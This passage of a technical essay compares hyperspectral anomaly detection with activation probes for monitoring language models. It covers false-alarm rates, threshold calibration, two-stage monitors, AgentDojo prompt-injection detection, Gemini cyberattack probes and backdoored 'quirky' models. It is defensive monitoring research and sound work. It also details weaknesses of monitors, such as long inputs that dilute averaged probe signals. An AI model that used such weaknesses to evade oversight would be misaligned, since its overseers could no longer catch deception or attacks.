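The guarantee also applies to each test separately, so the number of false alarms grows with the number of tests. Gagliardi and Reed set their threshold for one false alarm in 100,000 tests. The drone over Memphis recorded a block of 900,000 pixels every four seconds, so the same rate would give nine false alarms per block and about 570 in a four-minute flight.

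On that drone, Watson and colleagues' program rescaled the scores in each block so that the highest was 1, and they chose a threshold of 0.11 by eye instead of using a constant false-alarm rate. Under this rule every block produces at least one alarm, even over empty grass, and one very unusual object makes everything else in its block harder to flag.

### Ten deceptive conversations in a million

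Suppose a company monitors a million conversations, ten of which are deceptive. Its monitor detects 90 per cent of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It finds nine of the ten and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes more than 800 hours.

The same monitor would be far more useful if deception were more common. If 1,000 of the million conversations were deceptive, one alarm in 12 would be real.

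A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the number of detections lost depends on how far targets lie from the background. The table shows how many deceptive conversations out of ten are detected by two probes with Gaussian scores. Deceptive conversations average 5 standard deviations above ordinary ones for one probe and 3 for the other.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Found at 5 standard deviations | Found at 3 standard deviations |
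|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 7.7 | 1.0 |

At a threshold that leaves 100 false alarms to review, the weaker probe misses three quarters of the targets, even though its AUROC is 0.983, which most papers would report as a success.

### A good ranking with no detections

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured this gap between ranking and detection on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The monitors scored the agent just after it read the planted instructions, before its next action, and predicted whether it would carry them out.

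The agent attempted each case up to ten times, with random variation between attempts. Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt in a case scored above the threshold, and a detection if any successful attack did. There were 75 cases with at least one safe attempt and 38 with at least one successful attack, and some cases were in both groups. Gao set the thresholds using 100 other cases, aiming for false alarms in at most 5 or 10 per cent of cases.

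| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Attacks caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Attacks caught, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation over the request | 0.922 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.803 | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text only | 0.786 | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Text and last-token activation | 0.799 | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |

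The monitor with the highest AUROC caught nothing at the 5 per cent setting. Its AUROC was calculated from single attempts and the others from whole cases, so the figures are not strictly comparable. In any case, the threshold at the 5 per cent setting depends on the few ordinary cases with the highest scores, and if those score as high as the attacks, it ends up above nearly all the attacks.

The other three monitors had the opposite problem. At the 10 per cent setting, they raised false alarms in 18.7 to 20.0 per cent of cases. Gao calculated that, if the test cases resembled the calibration cases, the last-token monitor would raise this many by chance only about once in 570 times. The two sets used different user tasks, and a monitor would face the same kind of difference in practice. False alarms were also unevenly spread across tasks. At the 5 per cent setting, both of the text monitor's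 false alarms came from tasks in the messaging service Slack, where its rate was 14 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent overall.

This was a small test, with one kind of attack and one layer of one model. Gao planned for at least 40 cases with a successful attack but got 38, so the paper labels the evidence insufficient. Still, if the cases are independent, catching none of 38 makes a true detection rate above 8 per cent unlikely.

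Activations helped more on two other tasks. At the 5 per cent setting, adding them to a text monitor raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38 to 64 per cent, and detection of requests that a model would refuse from 61 to 72 per cent. The combined monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, respectively.

Gao also tried training the refusal monitor to do well only at false-alarm rates below 10 per cent. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 per cent setting it caught more refusals (81 instead of 78 per cent) with fewer false alarms. An operator who chose between the two versions by AUROC would have picked the worse one for that setting. But a similar attempt aimed at 5 per cent cut detection from 72 to 57 per cent.

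### What counts as one case

A false-alarm rate has to refer to something: a token, an attempt, a conversation or a user. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the agent makes ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on 5 per cent of attempts and each task involves ten attempts. If the false alarms are independent, an operator who expected them on 5 per cent of tasks would get them on about 40 per cent. The rate per task stays at 5 per cent if all ten attempts always trigger false alarms together, and reaches 50 per cent if no task has more than one. It therefore depends on how false alarms cluster within tasks as well as on the rate per attempt.

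To keep the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent per task with ten independent attempts, the operator needs a rate of about 0.5 per cent per attempt. Monitors that score every token need much stricter thresholds. For a 500-token answer, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per answer requires about 0.002 per cent per token if tokens are independent. Real tokens are correlated, so the correct rate is hard to calculate and easier to measure.

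Gao's solution is to decide first what work a false alarm creates for the operator. If a reviewer checks whole tasks, the threshold is set using the highest score among the safe attempts in each calibration task. This choice can greatly affect how many attacks a monitor catches. When Gao counted only the first attempt in each AgentDojo case and set new thresholds, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 attacks at the 5 per cent setting, compared with 2 of 38 when all ten attempts counted.

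### How many ordinary cases a threshold needs

Setting a threshold on held-out ordinary cases works only if there are enough of them. The simplest rule is to score n such cases and use the highest score as the threshold. If the operator wants at most 5 per cent of future ordinary cases to exceed it, the rule fails only when none of the n cases is in the top-scoring 5 per cent, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5 per cent when n reaches 59, so 59 cases give 95 per cent confidence that the threshold meets this target.

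For a maximum false-alarm rate α, the general formula at the same confidence is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

| Maximum false-alarm rate | Ordinary cases needed | False alarms per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

Gao's fourth task, which involved a web agent, had only 23 independent ordinary cases for calibration. This was too few for Gao's procedure to set a threshold, even at 10 per cent, although the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. A monitor with no threshold raises no alarms, but Gao warns against reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

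An operator who has only these minimum sample sizes usually gets a threshold that is too strict. For high-stakes requests, Gao had 69 calibration cases and had to set the threshold at the highest score. The combined monitor then raised false alarms on only 0.7 per cent of cases, instead of the 5 per cent allowed, and missed targets that a lower threshold would have caught.

More calibration data allow a lower threshold with the same confidence. The weaker probe in the earlier table detects 75 per cent of targets when its false-alarm rate is exactly 1 per cent. With 299 calibration cases, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest score, and the probe detects about 55 per cent of targets on average. With 3,000 cases, the operator can set it at the 21st highest score and detect about 71 per cent.

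The formula requires independent cases from the same population as future ones. Three thousand conversations from 20 users may contain far less information than 3,000 from different users. A random sample of recent traffic is usually better than a curated set of harmless prompts, but it may contain targets. For a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per cent, the operator needs about 300,000 ordinary cases. If ten conversations per million are deceptive, an unscreened sample of that size would include about three. If the monitor works well, these would have some of the highest scores, and the operator would set the threshold too high to catch others like them.

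### Passing alarms to a second monitor

A second monitor can check the first one's alarms before a person sees them. Suppose a probe that takes little compute flags about 10,000 of the million conversations, including nine of the ten deceptive ones, and a language model then reads only those 10,000. If the language model detects 90 per cent of deceptive conversations, has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and makes errors independent of the probe's, about eight deceptive conversations and 100 false alarms remain. About one alarm in 13 is real, and the language model has read only 1 per cent of the traffic.

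*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. The system screens prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. Google used the paper's findings when it added probes to the public version of Gemini.

Their main difficulty was long inputs. Users can send Gemini about a million tokens, and an attacker can put a short harmful request beside a large amount of harmless code. The researchers trained most probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on long inputs with and without attacks:

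| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which weights tokens unequally | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

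Averaging hid brief signals, as in the earlier 100-token example, while taking the highest score raised more false alarms on long text. One larger version of the highest-token probe flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long inputs. The ten-token window is a compromise because a single odd token has less effect on the window's average, but a harmful sentence can still fill the window.

Kramár and colleagues then paired the window probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The system passes prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. With about 8 per cent of prompts going to Flash, the pair had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash, and one setting of the pair had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges were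 wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving in cost is better established than the gain in accuracy.

How the two kinds of error are weighted also matters when targets are rare. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, so one percentage point of false alarms on a test set counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. With ten attacks in a million prompts, one point of false alarms means about 10,000 alarms, while ten points of missed attacks means one missed attack. A monitor can therefore do well on this measure and still produce too many alarms for people to review. On short, ordinary prompts, the window probe's false alarm rate was 0.7 per cent, or about 7,000 per million.

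### When both monitors make the same mistakes

The second monitor in the million-conversation example removed 99 per cent of the false alarms because its errors were independent of the probe's. Such independence is unlikely in practice. A conversation about a spy novel could trigger false alarms from both a deception probe and a language model used to detect deception. In the next table, the second monitor's overall false-alarm rate stays at 1 per cent, and only the proportion of the probe's false alarms that it repeats changes.

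| Probe's false alarms that the second monitor repeats | False alarms left | Alarms to review per real find |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 13 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 124 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 371 |

Testing each monitor separately on ordinary conversations would give the same results in every row, so an operator can discover the overlap only by running the second monitor on the first one's false alarms.

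The Gemini results suggest that the overlap can be large. The researchers tested both monitors on harmless security questions, such as how attackers carried out a well-known data breach. The window probe flagged 6.7 per cent of these and 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1 per cent and 0.3 per cent. If such questions made up 2 per cent of traffic (an invented figure) and the monitors' errors were independent within each kind of prompt, both monitors would flag about 210 harmless prompts per million. Multiplying their overall false-alarm rates would give an estimate of 47.

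When an alarm requires both monitors to agree, however, it helps if they miss the same targets, because the second monitor then discards fewer of the targets that the first one found. In the example, the pair finds eight deceptive conversations if the misses are independent, and could find all nine that the probe flagged if the misses overlap.

The second monitor is most useful when it draws on different evidence from the first. If both monitors read the same transcript, a confusing passage can mislead both. For an AI agent, the second monitor could check the agent's claims against a log of what its tools did.

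### How a search aircraft handled its alarms

The Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force, looked for missing aircraft with ARCHER, a system that combined two kinds of evidence. In a fact sheet, the Civil Air Patrol (2007) called ARCHER the first fully operational, large-scale hyperspectral system in the United States. The Patrol had spent almost $5 million on ARCHER and had 16 systems in operation. Stevenson, O'Connor and colleagues (2005) had shown in *Design and performance of the Civil Air Patrol ARCHER hyperspectral processing system* that ARCHER could detect and locate targets on the ground in real time, using test data from Southern California.

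ARCHER could match known spectra, look for anomalies, or compare a scene with an earlier flight. The Civil Air Patrol told its incident commanders in 2008 that anomaly detection was the most likely way to find a search-and-rescue target. After a detection, the program drew a yellow or red square around the target, recorded its position, and displayed a close-up from a second camera (Civil Air Patrol, 2007). The close-up had pixels about 8 centimetres across, compared with one metre in the hyperspectral image, so an operator could check the shape of an object flagged for its spectrum. The operator could also send the picture to the ground by satellite.

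Each crew included two ARCHER operators. After landing, analysts could replay the data at up to three times normal speed, or at half speed to check a section more carefully.

The false-alarm rate had to be extremely low for this to work. At its standard altitude and speed of 100 knots, ARCHER scanned a strip 500 metres wide, or about 1.5 million pixels a minute. At Gagliardi and Reed's rate of one false alarm in 100,000 pixels, the operators would have had about 15 false alarms to check every minute. To get one a minute, they would have needed a rate of about one in 1.5 million. These are calculations from the published specifications, because there seem to be no public counts of ARCHER's actual false alarms.

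False alarms were a problem in the 2007 search for the adventurer Steve Fossett, whose plane disappeared in Nevada. The Patrol programmed ARCHER with the signature of wheel covers that Fossett had left behind. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Search for Steve Fossett*, an incident commander says the desert has a lot of debris, and it is hard to tell "whether it's old mining junk or a dead airplane". The search teams together covered about 30,000 square nautical miles. If ARCHER had scanned that whole area, even one false alarm per million pixels would have produced about 100,000 false alarms. The Patrol advised using ARCHER only where a target was likely to be, such as near a plane's last radar position. That made the search faster and raised the share of alarms that were real.

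*Homeland Security* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found mixed opinions of ARCHER among the Patrol's state branches. Officials said it had been effective on past missions, but they also described it as a problematic and ageing technology that the Patrol no longer intended to support. Seven systems were still fully operational. Age alone could explain the decision, so the audit does not show that false alarms ended the programme.

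### Grouping alarms on a search-and-rescue drone

In *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Liu, Kyere and colleagues (2026) worked with the volunteer search team in Quinhagak, a remote village in Alaska. They placed objects that might lead searchers to a missing person, including waders, life jackets, fishing nets and backpacks, on a cluttered mudflat and in a patch of swamp grass. A drone then flew over both sites and ran ERX, the detector with a moving background.

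ERX scores single pixels, but a searcher needs to find objects, so the program keeps only dense clusters of flagged pixels. A cluster needed at least one flagged pixel whose eight neighbours were also flagged on the swamp grass, and a solid patch of 21 flagged pixels on the mudflat. The program then reports the position of each cluster's centre.

The counts in the table are our estimates from the published percentages, which imply about 61 labelled objects on the mudflat and 87 in the swamp grass.

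| Scene | Objects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mudflat, before grouping | 44 of 61 | 250 |
| Mudflat, after grouping | 34 of 61 | 26 |
| Swamp grass, before grouping | 38 of 87 | 12 |
| Swamp grass, after grouping | 25 of 87 | fewer than 1 |

Grouping removed about nine tenths of the mudflat's false alarms but also lost 10 real objects. In the swamp grass, it had few false alarms to remove and lost 13 real objects. Grouping works best against sensor noise and other errors that affect scattered pixels. A large piece of driftwood can still cause a false alarm because its pixels are unusual together, just as a misleading conversation can set off two monitors.

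For each scene, Liu and colleagues chose the score threshold that gave the highest share of real objects among the alarms. This requires labels, which a search team in a new place would not have. The best threshold differed between the two scenes, and higher thresholds tended to miss camouflaged objects, which are a main reason for using a hyperspectral camera.

The objects were also much closer together than they would be in a real search. The labelled mudflat data cover only 29 seconds of scanning, so the 26 false alarms came at a rate of almost one per second. An hour over similar ground would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and there might be only one life jacket to find. The swamp grass rate would give about 70 an hour, which a person could check.

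Liu and colleagues present their system as an aid to existing search methods, because it missed 45 per cent of the objects on the mudflat and 71 per cent in the swamp grass. The system flags possible locations, and the searchers decide which to visit. Watson and colleagues gave their operator a similar role. The operator could switch a handheld screen between the anomaly scores, the flagged pixels and an ordinary colour picture, and could change the threshold during the flight. Besides the inflatable tank, the detector flagged drainage grates and mismatched path tiles, which a person could dismiss at a glance.

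A reviewer can't check a conversation at a glance, since even a short transcript takes minutes to read. Grouping alarms could therefore save more time here than it does on a drone. If 10,000 alarms came from 300 prompt templates, a reviewer could read a few conversations from each template and deal with the rest together. But the operator shouldn't discard ungrouped alarms, because a model that lies only once would produce one.

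## Testing a detector when real targets are scarce

An operator can set a threshold using ordinary cases alone, but needs targets to find out how many the detector catches at that threshold. When targets are scarce, researchers test the detector on the few labelled real targets, implant artificial targets in real data, or measure how tightly the detector fits the background, which requires no targets.

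Real targets give the most direct evidence of how well a detector works, but there are usually few of them. If a detector finds eight of ten vehicles, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 44 to 97 per cent. This range assumes that the targets are independent. If the ten vehicles have the same paint and were photographed on one afternoon, they count as far fewer than ten independent targets, and the range should be wider.

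### Implanted targets

To implant a target, a researcher replaces a fraction f of an ordinary pixel b with a target spectrum t:

z = f t + (1 − f) b

With implanted targets, the researcher knows exactly where the targets are and can vary their strength. For example, *Target And Background Separation in Hyperspectral Imagery for Automatic Target Detection* (2018) describes implants of the mineral jarosite at eight fractions between 1 and 100 per cent. However, *Improvement of Anomoly Detection Algorithms in Hyperspectral Images using Discrete Wavelet Transform* (2012) points out that the implanting formula leaves out the effect of a real target on the pixels around it.

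The design of the implants can reverse the ranking of detectors. *GAN-based Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection* (2020) compares RX with SVDD, a method that draws a boundary around the background, on one scene with an implanted car spectrum and two scenes with real targets:

| Scene | AUROC of RX | AUROC of SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation near Cooke City, implanted targets | 0.303 | 0.946 |
| Airport, real targets | 0.953 | 0.481 |
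| Urban area, real targets | 0.991 | 0.980 |

A score of 0.303 means that RX usually ranked the implants as more ordinary than the vegetation. The paper doesn't explain why, but the formula suggests a reason. Replacing half of a pixel with the target halves the pixel's natural deviation from the mean, which cuts its squared deviation by three quarters. With this sensor's 126 bands, an ordinary pixel scores 126 on average, while a half-replaced pixel scores only about 32 plus whatever the target adds. The implants were blocks of 4 by 4 pixels in a patch of 100 by 100, with target fractions from 0.1 to 1. If there were ten blocks, with fractions in equal steps, they made up 1.6 per cent of the patch. In that case, we calculate that masking would limit the target's contribution to about 62 points on average and the implants' average score to at most 98, well below that of an ordinary pixel.

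Adding a vector to one ordinary activation at a time, and computing the background from untouched data, avoids both problems. Ten thousand activations then give ten thousand tests, but they all test the same direction, which the tester chose, and a model that lies may produce a different one. Implanting a behaviour through training, as in backdoored models, is more realistic because the model then computes the target activations itself.

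### Measuring the fit without any targets

A detector that flags scores above a threshold t encloses the background in an ellipsoid. Bachega, Theiler and Bouman (2011), in *Evaluating and Improving Local Hyperspectral Anomaly Detectors*, compare detectors by the volume of this ellipsoid at the same false-alarm rate, as Theiler and colleagues did when they tested the sparse matrix transform. With K bands and an estimated covariance matrix R, the volume is

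V = π^(K/2) / Γ(1 + K/2) · √|R| · t^(K/2)

where |R| is the determinant and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. If anomalies are equally likely to fall anywhere in a wide region, the chance of missing one is proportional to V.

In the invented grassland example, the true covariance matrix has a determinant of 225. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 9.2 and the ellipse covers about 434 square percentage points. A detector that ignored the covariance between the two bands would need a circle of about 955 square percentage points to keep 99 per cent of the grass inside. An anomaly equally likely to fall anywhere would then be 2.2 times as likely to be missed.

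Bachega and colleagues applied the test to local RX on the Cooke City image. At each window position, they estimated the covariance matrix from the outer ring and scored the pixels inside the guard window. They then chose one threshold for the whole image and averaged the logarithm of the volume over all positions. The scored pixels must not contribute to the estimate, because an overfitted covariance matrix encloses the data it was fitted to in a misleadingly small ellipsoid.

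Shrinkage and the sparse matrix transform did best with small windows, where the sample covariance did badly. With large windows the sample covariance matched them, but every method got worse because the windows included several kinds of ground. Bachega and colleagues suggest using these curves to choose the window size, which researchers otherwise often tune on labelled targets.

The operator of an activation monitor could use the same test to choose a shrinkage strength, or to decide whether groups of prompts should share a covariance matrix. The operator couldn't use it to choose between layers, because each layer has its own units and rescaling them changes the volume. Differences in volume are also hard to interpret in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a fit that is 1 per cent narrower in every direction has a volume about 10¹⁸ times smaller, although it would hardly change the detection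 rate for any particular target. The test depends on the assumption that anomalies could be anywhere, so a detector with a larger volume may still be better at finding lies.

### Doubts about hyperspectral benchmarks

In *You Only Train Once*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticise how their own field compares detectors. Researchers usually tune a detector on each test image and report its best result, although this tuning is impossible on a new image without labels. There are also few test images. ABU, a popular collection, has 13. Many neural-network detectors must be retrained for every image.

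Li and colleagues therefore built HAD100, a benchmark of 100 small images containing vehicles, boats and buildings. They also trained a network, AETNet, on 260 images without targets. AETNet transforms a new image so that anomalies stand out, and ordinary RX then scores the result. Jin, Zhu and Guo later tested several of the same detectors and their own new network in *Decoupled Complementary Spectral–Spatial Learning for Background Representation Enhancement in Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection* (2025). The table gives average AUROCs on the first 50 bands.

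| Detector | Li and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RX | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Local RX | 0.978 | not tested |
| Kernel RX | 0.962 | not tested |
| RGAE, a network retrained for each image | 0.900 | not tested |
| LREN, a network retrained for each image | 0.958 | 0.886 |
| Auto-AD, a network retrained for each image | 0.969 | 0.864 |
| AETNet, trained once | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Jin and colleagues' network, trained once | not tested | 0.995 |

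RX took about a fiftieth of a second per image and beat all three networks that need retraining, even though Li and colleagues had tuned the rival methods on the test images. The networks trained once did better than RX, and the improvement is larger than it looks, because AETNet reduced the share of target-background pairs ranked in the wrong order from 2.0 to about 0.75 per cent. But a small lead in a single paper is weak evidence. Auto-AD's score differs by 0.105 between the two papers, eight times AETNet's lead over RX, although both teams used the official code.

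HAD100 is also less varied than one might expect from 100 images, because they come from only ten flights and 38 of them come from a single flight. AETNet's training images came from the same ten flights. When Li and colleagues instead trained AETNet on images from an older sensor, its lead over RX on 100 bands shrank from 0.016 to 0.002. Creating the artificial anomalies differently during training restored most of the lead.

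A detector with a good AUROC on these images may still miss many target pixels. In *Are Machine Learning based methods more robust to poor image quality*, Steer (2026) ran RX and a newly trained AETNet on HAD100 at fixed thresholds. RX found 42 per cent of target pixels and AETNet found 47 per cent. On the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged pixels that are real targets, RX got 0.405 and AETNet 0.505. When Steer reduced the images to 16 by 16 pixels, RX's F1 score fell to 0.033 and AETNet's to 0.321. AETNet did better on the poor images, though Steer warns that RX estimates the covariance poorly from so few pixels.

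Small benchmarks remain common. *Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection via Group Sparse Low-Rank Tensor Factorization* (2026) introduces a detector and compares it with ten others on five scenes, mainly by AUROC. *Improved Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection via Unsupervised Subspace Modeling* (2025) also uses five datasets, but it separately compares detectors at false-alarm rates below 1 per cent, which matter more in practice. At those rates, its new method did slightly worse than RX on one of the five datasets, a forest scene.

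In *Is there a best hyperspectral detection algorithm?*, Manolakis, Lockwood and colleagues doubt that small gains in detector performance matter, because calibration errors, atmospheric changes and mismatched target spectra may easily outweigh them. They recommend the matched filter and the adaptive cosine estimator, provided that the operator keeps target-like pixels out of the covariance estimate and stabilises its inverse. Their argument concerns targets with known spectra, so it supports simple detectors in general more than it supports RX. They add that even if someone found the best possible detector, there might never be enough data to prove it. A rough calculation supports this last point, since a researcher would need about 3,200 independent targets for each detector to show reliably that one finds 92 per cent of targets and the other 90 per cent.

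### Models that follow a faulty rule for some names

Language-model researchers can create as many targets as they like by training a model to misbehave on cue. For example, "quirky" models answer correctly when the name Alice is in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced these tasks in 2023, using only those two names.

Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like names and 16 of the other kind, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising "Alice". The trusted set had four of the Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test set had the other 12 Alice-like names, 12 names of the other kind, and questions from the hardest quarter. Ordinary test prompts were now unfamiliar too, so an unfamiliar name no longer set the anomalous prompts apart. Mahalanobis detection on Mistral often got much worse, so it had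 probably relied partly on the name.

Besides raw activations, they tested several kinds of evidence, including attribution and probe shift. Attribution estimates how much the model's answer would change if part of its computation were replaced. Probe shift estimates how much such a replacement would mislead a probe that predicts the model's answer. They also tried the local outlier factor, which flags points whose surroundings are sparser than their neighbours'. The table gives average AUROCs across tasks.

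| Evidence and score | Data used to fit the detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | Trusted set and unlabelled test set | 0.791 | 0.936 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Trusted set | 0.762 | 0.846 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | Trusted set | 0.741 | 0.816 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Trusted set | 0.737 | 0.852 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | Trusted set | 0.639 | 0.827 |
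| Probe trained on common misconceptions | Separate labelled statements | not reported | 0.642 |

SPECTRE's quantum entropy score gave the best results, 0.79 on Llama and 0.94 on Mistral. It had the advantage of using the whole unlabelled test set, in which faulty-rule prompts were common. A live monitor that has to catch the first bad answer can use only the trusted set, and the best averages under that restriction were 0.76 on Llama and 0.85 on Mistral.

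Performance differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Across all the detectors, the mean AUROC for squaring numbers was 0.96 on Mistral and 0.97 on Llama, while for judging the sentiment of a text it was 0.49 and 0.53. Some failures may be due to the test rather than the detectors, since Llama hardly learned the faulty rule on several tasks. This explanation is less likely for sentiment, because the model had clearly learned two ways of answering.

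Another flaw affected a science-question task, in which more than 99 per cent of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99 per cent of the hard ones had the answer "false". Ordinary test questions therefore differed from the background in their answers as well as their difficulty, and the mean AUROC on Llama was 0.415, below chance.

Trying more detectors on the same activations added little. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor. Their correlation with those of an attribution-based detector was only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of evidence did not improve results.

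Choosing the best layer after the test would repeat hyperspectral researchers' habit of tuning on each scene. On the addition task, the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral averaged an AUROC of 0.891 across layers and reached 1.000 at layer 25, but an operator without labelled targets would not know to choose that layer. Johnston and colleagues report both figures, and their overall averages don't depend on choosing the best layer.

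### When the targets are already in the background

*Decodable but Not Detectable* describes an evaluation that made working detectors appear to fail. It concerns classifiers of images, texts and scanned documents, not deception monitors, but the same mistake is possible with any trusted set. The detector under test switches off different sets of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and measures how the model's internal summary of a document changes. Its AUROC on one benchmark was 0.326.

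The benchmark treated memos as the unfamiliar class, although the model had trained on memos and the detector's background data included them. The detector was right to find them ordinary. The remedy was to delete the memos from the training and background data and train the model again:

| Memos in the training and background data | New detector | Mahalanobis | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
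| Yes | 0.326 | 0.555 | 1.000 |
| No | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.985 |

The combination in the first row suggests a way to check for targets in the background. If a linear classifier trained with labels separates the targets almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95) but the best detector without labels stays below 0.65, the targets may have leaked into the background. In tests on image models, this check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases, on a pair of datasets that are hard to tell apart. A more reliable check is to remove the suspect class from the background and refit the detector, without retraining the model. In the 20 matched pairs, this raised the best detector's AUROC from a range of 0.25–0.78 to a range of 0.81–1.00.

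A company could make this mistake with a language model. If it fine-tunes a model on data that include deceptive role-play, and draws its trusted set from the same data, a test on deceptive role-play will make the monitor look useless.

### When whitening hides a readable signal

After the leak was fixed, the detectors without labels still usually did worse than the classifier with labels, which had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 in 19 clean comparisons. The largest gap was on posts about Macintosh hardware, where the classifier reached 0.88 and the best detector 0.60.

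Part of the reason is that a detector has to search every direction, while a classifier learns which one to use. Whitening also scales down the directions in which ordinary cases vary most, so it can widen the gap if the signal lies there. If the targets differ from the background mean by a vector Δ, the whitened squared distance is

ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = ‖Δ‖² Σᵢ sᵢ/λᵢ

where λᵢ is the background variance along axis i and sᵢ is the share of the squared difference along that axis.

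Suppose a detector takes 77 uncorrelated numbers as input. Seven have a variance of 100, and the other 70 have a variance of 1. A target lies three standard deviations from the mean in only one of them. The table shows how much this shift raises the target's average score, in standard deviations of the ordinary scores.

| Where the target differs | With whitening | Without whitening |
|---|---|---|
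| A high-variance number | 0.73 | 2.4 |
| A low-variance number | 0.73 | 0.02 |

A classifier given the right number to read would have an AUROC of 0.98 in either case. Whitening is safer when the operator knows nothing about the target, but it reduces sensitivity if targets reliably appear in the high-variance directions. In the four cases that *Decodable but Not Detectable* examines most closely, the 10 per cent of directions with the most variance held 86 to 94 per cent of the squared difference. Removing the whitening raised the new detector's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.908 on one text comparison, but lowered it from 0.838 to 0.808 on another. An operator with a few real targets can check whether they lie in the high-variance directions before deciding how much to whiten.

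### A protocol for testing an activation monitor

These failures suggest a way to test an activation monitor. We combined the steps ourselves, though most of them appear in existing sources.

1. Choose the layer, the shrinkage and the score before looking at the test labels. Measures of fit can help with the shrinkage, and similar tasks outside the final test can help with the rest. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends grouping datasets by the type of anomaly and data, because a detector's performance on one dataset is then better evidence about another in the same group.
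2. Split the data by source. Prompts from one template, user or generating model should all go into the background or all into the test, just as images from one flight should.
3. Use several types of target and report each separately. For deception, these might be false denials of a hidden goal, invented tool results and lies told under pressure. At least one type should play no part in designing the monitor.
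4. Include ordinary cases that are as unfamiliar as the targets. If the deceptive answers involve new names or a new language, so should some honest ones, with a separate false-alarm rate for them. A detector that responds only to novelty will flag both.
5. Train a classifier with labels on the same activations. If it succeeds where the monitor fails, check first whether the background contains similar targets, and then whether the signal lies in high-variance directions.
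6. Report the detection rate at the false-alarm rate the operator intends to use, with the threshold set on separate ordinary cases. As Gao's tests showed, a monitor with a high AUROC may catch nothing at that rate.

The report should also give the number of independent targets of each type. Detecting 80 targets out of 100 puts the true rate between 71 and 87 per cent, a much narrower range than detecting eight out of ten. An operator who has only five real cases of deception can use implanted behaviours for most of the test and keep the real cases out of all training and tuning. If the monitor scores the real cases far lower than the implants, the implants are probably too easy to detect.

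## Detecting targets made to resemble the background

Most benchmark images contain vehicles, boats and buildings that nobody tried to hide. Camouflage is harder to detect because its designer studies the same background that the detector models. Whether a detector can find a camouflaged target depends on how many of the measured features the designer has matched.

### Leaves and nets in the infrared

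People see wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres, so a paint can match foliage to the eye and still reflect the wrong amount of infrared light. Mikkelsen and Selj (2021), in *Spectral properties of multilayered oak leaves and a camouflage net*, list four features of a leaf's spectrum: a green peak near 550 nanometres, a steep rise near 680 called the red edge, a high plateau from about 800 to 1,300, and dips near 1,450 and 1,940 where water absorbs light. A pigment can imitate the green peak, but the red edge depends partly on reflections among the leaf's cells, and the dips depend on its water.

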